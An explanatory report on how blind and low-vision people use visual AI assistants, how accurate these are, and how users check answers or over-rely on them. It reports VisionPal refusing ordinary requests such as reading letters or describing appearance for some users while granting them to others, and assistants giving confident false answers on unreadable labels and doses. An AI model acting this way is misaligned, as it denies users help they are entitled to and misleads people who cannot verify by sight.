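# How Blind and Low-Vision Users Check Visual AI Assistants, and When They Over-Rely on Them

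## What do visual AI assistants do, and how often are they wrong?

Visual AI assistants are phone apps and wearable devices that describe photos or live video and answer questions about them. People who are blind or have low vision (partial sight that glasses do not correct) use them to read mail, tell one can from another, match clothes or get a sense of an unfamiliar room. How much these users can see varies widely, but many ask about things they cannot see, so they cannot check the answers by looking.

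### From photo to answer

Suppose someone wants to know what is in a can from the cupboard. They hold the phone over it and take a photo. The app may help them aim; Microsoft's Seeing AI, for example, beeps to guide a barcode into view. The app sends the photo to a multimodal model, an AI model that takes images as well as text and answers in language. The phone then reads the model's description aloud, such as "a can of beans on a kitchen counter." If the user asks what kind of beans, the model answers using the photo, the conversation so far and the new question, and the phone reads out the reply. The user can then ask something else, photograph the other side of the can, or open it.

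Most uses go beyond the first description. For *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) built VisionPal, a visual assistant app that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and gave it to 20 blind and low-vision people for two weeks. In 375 of 551 recorded uses (68%), the person continued into a conversation with the app. One participant asked about his clay sculptures part by part to learn how a sighted person would interpret them.

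Much of the trouble starts with the photo. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Morgan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people in the United States who use AI tools to describe images. Two-thirds called taking a good photo the hardest part of identifying a product. Most needed two or three photos, and nearly half said getting the information took two to four minutes. Some tools warn that a photo is unclear, but respondents complained that the warning seldom came with a way to fix it. One respondent wrote that for people blind from birth, "how to deal with photos completely escapes us."

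### The main services

Be My AI, the assistant inside the Be My Eyes app, was the most common tool in that survey, with 77% of respondents using it for products. Seeing AI followed at 70%, and 38% used the general chatbot ChatGPT. Be My Eyes also connects users with sighted people by live video, so a user who distrusts an answer from Be My AI can ask a person to look in the same app. In April, Be My Eyes (2026) announced that it had reached 1 million users and 10 million volunteers. Seeing AI is free, and Microsoft's *Seeing AI App Launches on Android* lists reading mail and identifying everyday products among the app's uses.

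Some assistants describe live video instead of a single photo. On October 1, 2026, Google launched Guided Vision, a mode of its voice assistant Gemini Live. *Gemini Live's camera just became much more useful for accessibility* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that users share their camera, hear descriptions as they move it and can ask questions. If the view is poor, spoken cues direct them to pan right, tilt down or step back. Google developed the mode with Aira, a company whose trained interpreters describe scenes to blind callers. According to Digital Matters' *Guided Vision in Gemini Live* (2026), those interpreters worked through tens of thousands of hours of data, and more than 1,000 of Aira's testers tried the model. Google warns users not to rely on it for navigation or detecting obstacles. InternetUA's *Google запустила в Gemini Live функцію для голосового опису побаченого через камеру*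 (2026) noted that Apple has a comparable feature, VoiceOver Live Recognition, on the iPhone and the Vision Pro headset.

Smart glasses also free the hands. Meta offers Live AI on its glasses, a continuous spoken conversation about what the camera captures. Since March 2026, Be My Eyes has also let wearers use their voice to start a video call with friends, family or a company's support team. Meta's *How to call a volunteer using Be My Eyes on AI glasses* warns that the camera sits on the left side and that volunteers cannot zoom the video. Envision (2026), which makes accessible AI tools, has been working with Google and the chip designer Arm to describe scenes and answer visual questions on the phone itself.

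### From recognizers to multimodal models

Earlier assistants were closer to a set of separate tools. *What's new with Seeing AI* (Shaikh, 2019) describes an app that read printed text and handwriting, identified banknotes, looked up products by barcode and used facial recognition to describe people. Captioning models added short descriptions of whole scenes, but these weren't very good. Before VisionPal, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues ran a diary study with an app built on Microsoft's captioning models, and only 32% of its 316 descriptions matched what a human would have given. Their average accuracy was 1.96 out of 3, compared with 2.9 for GPT-4o. They also cite an older test in which Seeing AI and a rival device, OrCam, read every word in printed material such as magazines but only 13% of the words on curved surfaces such as pill bottles. The figures for these older tools are now out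 of date.

Multimodal models replaced a set of single-purpose tools with one system that accepts any question about any image. This is a large gain, but it can also make failures harder to notice. A barcode reader that finds no barcode returns nothing, so the user knows it has failed, whereas a multimodal model can respond to a blurred photo with a fluent, specific description that is wrong.

### Four ways an answer fails

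In the narrow sense, a hallucination is a statement that nothing in the image supports. Researchers often use the word for any false answer (Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues count a wrong dosage as one). Respondents to the survey by Garg and colleagues encountered captions that were "completely made up" less often than any other error on the list.

Respondents' most common problem was omission, where a description was accurate but left out the one thing they wanted to know. One respondent wanted the color of a lipstick and got everything on the packaging except the color name. Another could not find out whether a package of meat held pork chops or neck bones. *AI can describe a picture, but it still struggles to understand* (Mirchandani, 2026) reported on University of Maryland research in which Be My AI often gave lengthy answers instead of the specific information people needed.

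In a misreading, the model incorrectly identifies an object or text that is present. Garg's respondents reported that assistants identified green beans as spark plugs, an error so absurd that it is almost harmless. They also reported that assistants identified canned pears as canned peaches, in a household where one person is allergic to peaches, and gave completely different names for medicines. VisionPal's errors on text included reading 200 mg dosages as 100 mg.

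Abstention is an explicit refusal, or a statement that the assistant cannot answer. It is the only one of the four that users can recognize from the reply alone, and it is sometimes the right response to a bad photo. It can also be inconsistent. VisionPal declined to read names and addresses on letters for some participants but read out salary information for others. In that study, 22.2% of replies were wrong answers and 10.8% were abstentions.

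*VIABLE* (2026), a benchmark for visual AI assistants, distinguishes eleven types of failure, including wrong left-right directions, conclusions that go beyond the visible evidence, and definite answers when the image is too blurry to support one. This last failure was severe in open models from early 2025. *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (2025) tested video models on questions that could not be answered from the video. LLaVA-Video, one of the two best models, scored 78.2% on ordinary descriptive questions but 7.7% on the unanswerable ones, where the correct response was to say that the question could not be answered.

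### How accurate the models are now

The best current models seldom fail on a single try when the image is clear. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, more than half of them about an image. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly. The paper also tested consistency, using groups of four close variants of a question. A model passed a group only if it answered each variant correctly four times, for sixteen correct answers in all. The same five models passed 86% of the groups on average.

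If errors fell at random, a model that is right 97% of the time would get sixteen answers in a row right only about 61% of the time. The real figure is higher because errors cluster on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra, the top scorer, got 97.9% of questions right at least once in four tries and 97.5% right all four times. Asking it the same question about the same picture again from scratch would therefore hardly ever expose a mistake. Slightly changing the picture or wording might, because when one of the twelve best models made a mistake in a group of four variants, it usually got only one of them wrong.

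Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. Extra reasoning time did little to improve performance on visual questions. On Gemini 4 Carbon, moving from low to high effort raised the consistency score from 55% to 98% on mathematical and algorithmic questions, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones. Models declined to give a definite answer in only 4% of the cases they got wrong. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest tasks for the human testers but among the hardest for the models, so a question that seems trivial to a user is not a good reason to trust the answer.

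These numbers do not translate directly into a daily error rate, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already gotten wrong, which makes the test harder than ordinary life. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) selected even more strongly for difficulty. It started with visual questions that three people had all answered correctly and dropped the ones that were easy for models, leaving 2,876. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 65.6% of those within three tries, and 27.5% of the counting questions among them. These results help identify weaknesses but are little help in estimating how often an assistant misreads a cereal box. Accuracy also depends on the model. The weakest of Kelly's 18, the small and fast Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, was right 69% of the time on a single try, and an assistant that has to be quick or cheap may well run on a small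 model.

Neither test includes the kind of photo that blind people take. Garg and colleagues collected 1,859 such photos, all showing household products that sighted people could identify, and counted a caption as correct only if it got the product, brand and variety right. The models they tested date from 2024 and 2025.

| Photos taken by blind people | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
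|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear (729) | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| One flaw (460) | 82.8% | 78.7% | 55.7% | 48.3% |
| Several flaws (670) | 69.4% | 66.9% | 36.1% | 27.8% |

The flaws were mostly blur, bad framing and rotation. Blur reduced accuracy the most, and it tends to leave the large brand name readable but not the small print that gives the flavor or strength. The researchers chose the photos based on their quality, so averaging the columns would not give a meaningful overall rate. The main finding is that GPT-4.1 was close to perfect on good photos but missed nearly a third of products when photos had several flaws, even though a sighted person could still make out the pictures.

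An assistant can also give a right answer based on the wrong part of the picture. In *Evaluating Visual Language Models on Visual Grounding for Visually Impaired People*, Azim, Borg and colleagues (2026) masked regions of photos from blind users to see which regions affected a small open model's answer. Those regions overlapped only partly with the ones that contained the evidence. The researchers caution that their tool for dividing the image into regions may have caused the mismatch, so the finding is tentative.

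None of these studies tests the strongest models of late 2026 on photos taken by blind users. Those models probably name a well-photographed product correctly nearly every time, but still fail noticeably more often when the photo is blurred or cuts off part of the product. How much more often is still an open question, and many users' photos have these flaws.

### What a glance does

A sighted person who asks a phone about a can also sees the can, so they can check the answer immediately without relying on the model. They would notice if the model identified a can of green beans as spark plugs. A blind person could catch that error by touch, but not a confusion between pears and peaches, because the cans feel the same. Garg's respondents often found such errors late. One noticed that a prescription was taking far too long to finish and called the pharmacy.

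Partial sight helps users catch some errors but not others. VisionPal's participants ranged from people with no light perception to people with low vision, one of whom was also color-blind. A person who can make out shapes and strong colors may notice that what the assistant called a "red box" is a blue bottle, but still be unable to tell 100 mg from 200 mg on the label. Current models make many errors in details like the dose. In 40% of the failures Kelly and colleagues examined, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element.

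Checking means anything a user does to test whether an answer is true, such as shaking a can or calling a volunteer. It differs from asking the assistant to confirm a guess about the scene ("Is there orange juice?"), which is also called verification. In that case the user is testing their own belief, and the assistant's reply may still need checking.

Over-reliance is accepting or acting on a wrong answer that the user should have doubted, given the stakes and the burden of checking. Taking the wrong soup from the cupboard because the assistant misread the label hardly qualifies, but taking the wrong pills might. More than 45% of Garg's respondents said they mostly or almost always rely on AI alone to read a medication label. Under-reliance is rejecting or not using correct answers. It also has drawbacks, because users lose time and privacy and have to ask other people for favors.

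## How often do users ask for verification, evidence or advice?

About one in five questions that blind and low-vision people ask a visual AI assistant are requests to confirm a guess about the scene, which researchers call "verification." More than half ask for a fact about what is in the picture, which researchers call "evidence." Requests for advice are rare. These shares are rough because they come from the diary study of VisionPal and its pilot, which drew on the same 20 people. Despite the category names, the shares also don't show how often users test the assistant.

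### Where the categories come from

The VisionPal researchers borrowed their categories from a study of internet forums. For *Fully Authentic Visual Question Answering Dataset from Online Communities*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) collected 64,696 questions with images from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites on subjects from botany to law. They used the language model GPT-3.5 to generate a list of 11 kinds of user intent. They cut the list to seven by comparing it with earlier classifications of text questions and search queries, then added "other." Two researchers labeled 105 questions over four rounds, adjusting the definitions where they disagreed, until their labels matched 87.5% of the time.

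| Type | What the question asks for | Share of forum questions |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Steps or guidelines for doing something in real life | 19% |
| Evidence-based | The definition, features, description or process of a thing, idea or event, or of one of its attributes; also translations | 18% |
| Verification | A yes/no or multiple-choice answer that confirms or refutes a hypothesis about a fact | 17% |
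| Advice | Personal guidance, where the asker expects a subjective recommendation | 16% |
| Identification | The name of an object or other entity | 10% |
| Opinion | A subjective view, such as whether something is good or bad | 10% |
| Reason | The causes of an action or event (most "why" questions) | 8% |
| Other | Anything else | 1% |

Some questions fit more than one type, so the definitions set an order of precedence: verification over evidence, and instruction over advice. For example, "Is this shirt blue?" counts as a verification question and "What color is this shirt?" as an evidence question, although both are about the shirt's color.

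Someone who asks an "evidence-based" question wants a fact about the thing shown, not the evidence for the answer. Chen and colleagues match this category to ones that other researchers had called "factual," "factoid" and "description," and any of those names would have been clearer.

The verification category is just as easy to misread. Its definition describes these as fact-checking questions, but users are checking their own guesses, not the assistant's replies.

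In the forum study, Chen and colleagues write that blind people's intents differ significantly from those of forum users, and that only identification appears both in their list and in an earlier classification of blind people's questions. In a sample of 100 forum images, 84% were screenshots, and people asked specialized questions, such as what the third character on a sign in Taipei was. Blind users of an earlier photo app typically asked "What is this?" or "What does this say?" A scheme built for forum users therefore won't necessarily suit blind users, and the VisionPal researchers changed it.

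### The moldy cheese

One VisionPal participant, a man with low vision, wanted to know whether some cheese was still fresh. He asked the app, "Is there any blue mold on the cheese?" VisionPal replied that there was no visible blue mold, but a friend nearby then confirmed that there was.

His question is a verification question in the forum sense because he suspected mold and wanted a yes or no. Asking what the surface of the cheese looked like would have been an evidence question, and "Should I throw this away?" would have been a request for advice. In all three cases he would have been relying on VisionPal's answer. He didn't question that answer in anything he typed, and it was the friend who checked it.

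It is hard to tell how often users check an assistant's answers by counting their verification questions. Researchers take these counts from the chat, which doesn't record checks such as asking a friend to look or smelling the food, so a user who asks no verification questions may still check everything by hand. Users may also ask many verification questions without checking the answers independently.

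The model also may not have misread the photo. The friend presumably looked at the cheese itself, and the mold may have been on a side the camera didn't catch. "No visible mold" could then have described the picture fairly but still been the wrong answer for someone about to eat the cheese.

A question's type can also obscure its purpose. Another participant asked whether there was a patch of dirt in the foreground next to the sidewalk. He had left old furniture out for donation and wanted to know if someone had collected it. Coders can tell from the wording that this is a verification question, but they need his explanation to know why he asked.

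### What people asked VisionPal

The VisionPal study ran from October to December 2024. Its participants were aged 19 to 75; 13 identified as blind and 7 as having low vision. All but two lived in the United States, and all had used Seeing AI or Be My AI before. After an introductory video call, they used the app for two weeks. Each use became a diary entry that ended with a short survey about how satisfied they were and how much they trusted the information. The researchers then interviewed each participant for 60 to 90 minutes and went back over particular entries.

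Two design choices probably affected what people asked. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to describe each photo in one sentence and leave out anything obvious to a blind person. They kept the descriptions short to see what people would ask next. They also told participants not to make critical decisions based solely on the app, which may have kept some medical and safety questions out of the diaries.

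The pilot used the forum categories almost unchanged. Gonzalez Penuela, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Use of MLLM-Enabled Applications for Visual Interpretation*, picked six participants at random and ten diary entries from each. These 60 entries contained 80 questions:

- 41 evidence questions (51%), such as whether a loaf of bread had fiber and how much
- 17 identification questions (21%)
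- 14 verification questions (18%)
- 8 questions (10%) asking for instruction, opinion, advice or a reason, including one about how much Tylenol to take

One man asked half of the verification questions and 33 of the 80 questions overall. Without him, the verification share drops to about 15%. He was also the participant who argued with the app, often feeling he had to challenge it and steer it toward a correct answer. While he was setting up a braille embosser, a printer that produces raised dots, VisionPal told him the ink cartridges had braille labels, which they did not. Some of his seven verification questions may therefore have been challenges to something VisionPal had just told him rather than guesses about the scene, but the pilot doesn't separate the two.

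For the full study, the researchers reviewed all 551 recorded uses and found 626 questions. They excluded 77 because the photo was too blurry, close or incomplete to determine the answer, leaving 549.

The researchers also split up the evidence category. It had covered half of all questions in the pilot, and it mixed tasks that place very different demands on a model, such as reading the small print on a medicine bottle and judging whether a pomegranate looks ripe. After a first round of coding with the forum categories, they added categories for the visual task involved: reading text and graphics, describing a visual feature, giving a general description, and locating something.

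| Question type | Example from the study | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text and graphics | "Tell me the text of the signs." | 156 | 28% |
| Identification | "What kind of keyboard is it?" | 121 | 22% |
| Verification | "Is there orange juice?" | 104 | 19% |
| Visual features | "What color is the shirt?" | 86 | 16% |
| General description | "Describe my image on the screen." | 61 | 11% |
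| Localization | "In which position is root beer?" | 21 | 4% |

The four visual tasks together make up 59% of the questions, somewhat more than the evidence share in the pilot. The verification share is close to both the pilot figure and the 17% on the forums, though I hesitate to call this a regularity.

 The forum figure rests on only 105 questions, from people with quite different needs, and the match may well be a coincidence.

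Advice and instruction are missing from the table, whose six types add up to all 549 questions. Yet the researchers defined both categories and gave an example of each ("Will this supplement help me?" is the one for advice). Participants did ask such questions, including one who wanted to know how to change the black ink cartridge in his printer. Perhaps the coders judged these questions unanswerable from the photo, or moved them into other types.

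The researchers also coded what participants wanted from each use of the app, which gives a better idea of how common these requests were. They weighted the results so that heavy users didn't dominate. "Receiving guidance," which covers both advice and instruction, made up 3.15% of uses. The participant's goal was unknown in another 22%, so the real figure could be higher, but it is still well below the 35% of forum questions that asked for instruction or advice. People go to a forum for expertise, whereas VisionPal's users mostly wanted to know what was in front of them.

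### How firm is the one-in-five figure?

The boundaries between question types are loose. "Do you see headphones on the floor?" was classified as localization, although it is a yes/no question about whether something is there. "Does it have realistic features?" was classified as visual features, and a question about whether a face mask was on the right way was classified as instruction. Under the forum rules, at least the headphones question should count as verification. Conversely, the VisionPal researchers give "What type of event does it look like this photo is capturing?" as an example of verification, although it contains no guess.

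Some subjectivity in labeling users' questions and diary entries is unavoidable. Chen and colleagues hired two workers to label 105 forum questions and trained them one-on-one, but the two still disagreed on 25 questions, and a third worker broke the ties. In the VisionPal study, three researchers coded two participants' diaries together and then divided up the rest, and one of them reviewed all the codes. In the pilot, a single researcher coded 40 of the 60 entries.

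The sample is a bigger limitation. The 549 questions came from 20 people, who each asked between 6 and 65, and the five most active asked 42% of the total. Because the questions are not independent of one another, the margin of error on the verification share is likely wider than the roughly three percentage points either way that independent questions would give. A different group of 20 people, or a group with one fewer very active participant, could easily have produced a noticeably different mix.

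### How often VisionPal was right

VisionPal's opening descriptions were good. The researchers found nothing false in 92% of them. Its answers to follow-up questions were much worse, even though the researchers counted only questions that the photo could settle:

| Outcome | Questions | Share of 549 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 311 | 56.6% |
| Incomplete, but nothing false | 35 | 6.4% |
| Partly false | 43 | 7.8% |
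| Entirely false | 79 | 14.4% |
| Abstained | 59 | 10.8% |
| Ignored the question | 4 | 0.7% |
| Technical failure | 18 | 3.3% |

The partly and entirely false answers make up the 22.2% given earlier. For a user, the error rate among relevant answers matters more, and it is slightly higher. VisionPal gave a relevant answer to 468 questions, and 122 of those answers (26%) were at least partly false.

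Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. Its discussion reports 331 correct answers, but the accompanying percentage, 56.6%, only fits 311. The reported localization error rate of 31.8% would fit 7 questions out of 22, but no whole number out of 21. These errors are too small to affect the overall findings.

Accuracy varied greatly by question type, which is the best argument for splitting up the evidence category. VisionPal correctly answered 77.1% of questions about visual features, 68.3% of verification questions and 57.9% of identification questions. Questions about text were the most common and had the worst results. Of the 156 text questions, only 64 (41%) got a correct or partially correct answer, while 54 got an answer with false information and 28 got a refusal. Excluding refusals and failures, 46% of text answers contained an error. Many of these errors were in numbers that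 people would act on, such as oven temperatures, cooking times, portion sizes and medicine doses.

The 68.3% for verification is less reassuring than it looks, because random guessing would get about half of yes/no questions right but would rarely get the cooking time on a packet. A bare answer like "there is no mold" also gives the user little to check, whereas a long description of a cheese might include a detail that contradicts what they can feel or smell.

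A question that includes a guess can also mislead the model. Chen and colleagues describe a forum user who posted a photo of a plant and asked how to get rid of the mold. The growth was moss or algae and didn't need removing, but all six models they tested, which date from 2023 or earlier, accepted that it was mold. In the cheese example, the app made the opposite error and wrongly ruled out mold when the user suggested it.

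VisionPal's refusals had little to do with uncertainty. Most of its refusals to read text came when the model treated the content as sensitive, and about one use in six (16.5%) involved something sensitive, such as medical or financial details or a person's face. The app was inconsistent about more than letters. It repeatedly refused to tell one participant about gender or eye color, but described two others' appearance. When text was unreadable, it tended to give a confident-sounding answer anyway. The accuracy figures leave out the 77 unanswerable questions, where the app should have said it didn't know, so they probably understate how often users heard something false.

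Accuracy was higher in the pilot, at 72.5%, but the pilot covered only six people and their results varied. One got correct answers to all six of her questions, while another got wrong answers to 4 of 11. Both sets of figures are also for an August 2024 model. The current models discussed earlier make far fewer mistakes on clear images, so these error rates are not reliable estimates for today's assistants. The mix of questions may change more slowly, though people who find that an assistant reads labels reliably might start asking it for more.

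### How much people trusted it

Participants completed the survey for 446 of the 551 uses. Their average trust rating was 3.76 out of 5, between "somewhat trustworthy" (3) and "trustworthy" (4). They gave the top rating 109 times and one of the two lowest ratings 26 times. Satisfaction was higher, at 4.13 out of 5.

VisionPal's trust and satisfaction ratings are both well above those for older technology. *Understanding Use Cases for AI-Powered Visual Interpretation Services* (Gonzalez, Collins and Azenkot, 2024) describes the earlier 16-participant diary study with captioning models. Participants' trust averaged 2.43 on a four-point scale, and their satisfaction averaged 2.76 out of 5. VisionPal's trust rating is 3.07 when converted to the same four-point scale.

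These ratings are a poor guide to accuracy. Low scores typically followed errors that the user had discovered by acting on the answer or asking a sighted person. The man with the cheese gave a low trust score because his friend was there, and he might have given the same answer a 4 if nobody had caught the mold. Someone who got the wrong seat number on a plane and found out during boarding gave the lowest possible satisfaction score. The average of 3.76 therefore reflects both how often the app was right and how often users found out about its mistakes, and we can't separate the two from the ratings alone.

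Still, participants gave low trust ratings more often at work (11.7% of uses) and in transit (7%) than elsewhere, and more often when reading text than when pursuing other goals. That fits the accuracy figures, so people seem to have had some sense of where the app was weak. One participant in the pilot told Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues that she never fully trusted the app, partly as "a personal policy."

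### Be My AI and the older VizWiz questions

*Say It My Way*, a University of Maryland study (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026), examined the commercial assistant Be My AI rather than a research app like VisionPal. The researchers recruited 11 blind people, four totally blind and seven legally blind. In a lab session, they taught participants ways to steer the assistant's answers, such as asking for less detail or stating a goal. Participants then used Be My AI in daily life for ten days and submitted 363 interactions, each of which could include several photos and questions. The researchers interviewed them afterwards.

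The researchers compared these interactions with 495 questions from VizWiz, an earlier app through which blind people sent a photo and a single question to sighted people. Identification accounted for 44% of the VizWiz questions but only 8.79% of the Be My AI interactions. In Be My AI, 40.38% of interactions involved asking for more description, 20.33% involved reading text and 9.62% involved finding or orienting something. The last category is new compared with VizWiz, and users made these requests even though Be My AI is not meant as a mobility aid, according to its terms.

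Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues explain the drop by noting that Be My AI describes every photo before the user can ask anything, so "What is this?" usually has an answer already. The VisionPal results are consistent with this. VisionPal also opened with a description, but it was only a sentence long, and identification made up 22% of the questions. Participants often asked because the first description was too broad, for instance when it recognized an anime figurine but not the character. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, since one counts questions and the other counts whole interactions, but it makes sense that people ask for whatever the opening description leaves out.

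The comparison of unanswerable questions is less reliable. They made up 7% of the VizWiz sample and 5.49% of the Be My AI interactions. In another 10.44% of the Be My AI interactions, the user solved the problem by sending more photos. But Chen and colleagues report that only 71% of the questions in the public VizWiz dataset are answerable, which would put the unanswerable share at 29%. Because the estimates for VizWiz differ so widely, the gap of one or two points between it and Be My AI is too small to be meaningful.

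The Maryland breakdown of questions has no separate share for verification. Participants did ask for confirmation, such as whether a bag contained broccoli, whether there was snow on the grass and whether a park bench was empty. The researchers discuss these questions under identification, so a question that the VisionPal team would have called verification could be in a different category here. One man who had heard an implausible price asked whether the tag actually said $69.99, which was worded as a verification question but was meant to challenge the assistant.

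Requests for advice are hard to count for a similar reason. One woman who was deciding whether to wear high heels to a concert asked Be My AI whether it was wet outside. Another participant, who was trying to eat less salt, said at first that she would just ask how much sodium a product contained and saw no need to mention her goal. Both turned a decision into a question of fact. Coders who go by the wording will miss many such decisions, so the low share of advice questions doesn't mean that assistants have little influence on what people decide.

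People may also ask for advice more often once they know they can. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues taught participants several techniques in the lab, including stating a goal, which participants later used in their diaries to get suggestions, including for a kitchen remodel. The woman who was watching her salt intake named this technique as a favorite. The training makes the Maryland diaries a less useful record of what people ask spontaneously, but its effect suggests that the mix of questions depends partly on habit.

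### Nobody has counted "How do you know?"

None of these studies counts requests for justification, in which a user asks what an answer is based on. The forum categories include "reason," but that covers questions about the causes of events, such as why a light bulb doesn't work. In the Maryland study, "chain-of-thought prompting" refers to users explaining their own reasons to the assistant, rather than the usual sense of getting a model to reason step by step. For example, one user asked about cups near a soup box and explained that she didn't want to spill anything.

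A missing category doesn't prove that nobody asked. A coder would have had to put a question like "How can you tell it's ripe?" under some other type. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues have published 408 of their lab and diary interactions, so other researchers could look for such requests, though the 11 participants had just had a lesson in prompting and so are hardly typical.

The VisionPal study provides the closest thing to a count of people testing the assistant, in its data on users' goals rather than their questions. About 6% of uses, weighted by participant, were for learning about the app, which includes testing its accuracy and exploring how it interprets a picture. One participant wanted to see whether it would accurately describe the table in front of them. The category also includes curiosity about a new app, so the share of deliberate tests must be smaller than 6%, and it may fall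 further once the novelty wears off.

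## How do people check an answer about something they cannot see?

Blind and low-vision users check an assistant's answers by using touch, sound, memory and common sense, trying a second app, or asking someone who can see. Most of what researchers know about this comes from interviews. *Misfitting With AI* (Alharbi, Lor and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed account, based on interviews with 26 people in the United States in September and October 2023. One had low vision and 25 were totally blind, though 12 of those could perceive light. Before each interview, the researchers asked the participant for one answer from a visual assistant that they felt confident about, one they were unsure of and one they doubted.

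All 26 participants used Seeing AI, but only seven used Be My AI, which was still in beta testing. Most of the errors they described therefore came from older text and object recognizers. For *Beyond Visual Perception*, Xie, Yu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 users of Be My AI, ten blind and four with low vision, and collected 50 of the app's descriptions from participants and social media. When the app hallucinated details or misjudged a scene, these users, like the earlier participants, relied on spatial memory, sound, their own judgment and human helpers.

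### Trying the app on familiar things

Alharbi and colleagues asked what advice participants would give a beginner. Most said to play with the apps and find out what they are good and bad at, and one added that beginners should test them on things where a wrong answer does no harm. Another participant tried Be My AI in a bar they knew well, and it listed brands the bar didn't sell. The participant thought the app had recognized one bottle of tequila, assumed the bottle beside it was tequila too, and made up a brand.

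A test like this gives the user a rough error rate for one kind of task, but it can't show whether the next answer is right. The rate may not apply to other tasks. Someone who tries the app on cereal boxes learns little about how well it reads a curved pill bottle. The rate can also go out of date. Tang, Abdolrahmani and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 blind screen reader users between April and September 2024 for *Everyday Uncertainty*. One had spent a lot of time learning what she could ask Be My AI about her photos, but she was unsure how long that knowledge would hold because the models seemed to change almost daily.

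One of Tang's co-authors, who is blind, tried a cleverer test. He asked Be My AI to describe a radiator's control panel, then switched buttons on and off and reworded his question to see whether the descriptions changed to match. Because he knew what he had changed, he could notice when a description missed it. Repeating the same question about the same photo can reveal inconsistent answers, but not a mistake that the app makes every time.

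That still wasn't enough for him to notice that the app was getting details wrong, such as calling the power button green when it was unlit. He found out only when he went over the panel with his partner. Presumably he knew which buttons he had pressed but not exactly what the panel should look like afterwards. He called the discovery a turning point in how much he trusted the app.

### Touch, sound and context

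Users can catch some wrong answers by touch or sound. One of Alharbi's participants can tell beans, corn and tomatoes apart by shaking the can. An app described another participant's package as "possibly ice pop or possibly ice cream bar," but the participant felt the cellophane and the shape underneath and knew it was three ears of corn. A third was looking for a particular dress shirt. Seeing AI called it light blue, but the participant was fairly sure from the material that it was the lavender one.

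Users can do these checks in seconds without help. But they have to know the object by feel already, and the objects it could be confused with have to feel different. The shirt test would fail with two shirts of the same fabric, and shaking an item doesn't reveal its expiry date.

People also use context to correct misread text. Text recognition often mistakes the letter "m" for "rn," so a web address comes out as "dot corn" instead of "dot com." One participant said they correct this error without thinking. Another heard a snack's name read as "Heetos" and was pretty sure it was Cheetos.

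People can use context to catch nonsense, but they can miss plausible mistakes. Seeing AI told one participant to complete some paperwork by October 1, when the printed "10/01" meant January 10. Both dates were plausible, and the rest of the sentence didn't reveal the error. Obvious errors like "dot corn" are probably also getting rarer, because multimodal models tend to make fluent mistakes. When VisionPal misread a dose, the wrong dose sounded as plausible as a correct one.

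Background knowledge can also draw attention to the wrong detail. Adnin and Das (2024), in *I look at it as the king of knowledge*, interviewed 19 blind people between January and March 2024 and sent them a photo of a man walking a dog. Be My AI described a guide dog that appeared to be a black Rottweiler, with the man's cane in his left hand and the leash in his right. Three participants doubted the breed, because guide dogs are rarely Rottweilers. Adnin and Das point out that the dog wore no harness or other sign that it was a guide dog. They also note that the app had swapped the cane and the leash, an error that knowing about guide dogs did not help participants catch.

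### Asking someone who can see

Asking a sighted person is the closest substitute for looking. Alharbi's participants planned this kind of help for important matters and otherwise asked when it was convenient. One participant, who works in a school, used Be My AI to get a sense of the staff room, and the description included a vending machine. This seemed odd because no other staff room they had known had one. When some colleagues came in, the participant waited for a gap in the conversation and asked them, and they confirmed that the machine was there. The check took little effort and kept the participant from rejecting a correct answer.

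Casual checks depend on who happens to be around and when. Another participant asks about the color of their shirt when the paratransit service picks them up, which is too late to change it. Sometimes asking once is enough. One participant had their father show them where to aim the phone on a utility bill to capture the amount due but not the account number, and the layout is the same every month.

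Sighted helpers make mistakes too. One of Tang's participants recounted that an AI description said a person's hands were on a braille book. A trained interpreter from Aira agreed, but the object looked more like a sheet of candy buttons. The interpreter may have seen what the description suggested. A helper who is asked "What is under their hands?" without hearing the AI's answer would give a more independent check.

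Asking a person for help has drawbacks besides the time it takes. Some of Tang's participants were reluctant to start again with a random volunteer after spending time in a conversation with the AI. One woman said that helpers sometimes assume she can't do things because of her age, and describe everything when she wants one small piece of information. Many of Tang's participants called a volunteer or an interpreter only when the benefit was clear, such as when they had to find something specific in a large space.

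### Comparing apps and devices

Many of Alharbi's participants ran the same item through a second tool. One student skims letters from their college with Seeing AI and also runs them through a portable scanner. When Seeing AI's document mode reported that no image was visible, another participant switched to its short-text mode, which read the page.

When two tools disagree, users may not know which to trust. One participant photographed a room to find out what was in it and compared the answers from Seeing AI and TapTapSee, an app that identifies objects. One app identified an object as a clock and the other as a hat. The participant knew that at least one app was wrong, but not which, and wondered whether the object was either. Sometimes no second tool can check the answer. Be My AI listed the buttons on a participant's grill in an order the participant knew was wrong. Seeing AI couldn't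 help determine the right order because the buttons had symbols and the app was designed to read text.

Agreement between tools is reassuring only if they tend to make different mistakes. Suppose two apps are each wrong 22% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 5% of questions, and they would rarely give the same wrong answer. If they always made the same errors, an answer they agreed on would still have a 22% chance of being wrong.

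Real tools fall somewhere between making independent errors and making the same ones, and they are often closer to the second than users realize. Be My AI was built on OpenAI's GPT-4, so comparing it with the GPT-4 version of ChatGPT provided little independent confirmation. In *I'm Always a Little Skeptical of It*, Perera, Ananthanarayan and colleagues (2026) observed 12 blind screen reader users working on spreadsheets with AI tools. Nine of them checked one model's output with another, and agreement between models sometimes gave them false confidence because the models failed in similar ways.

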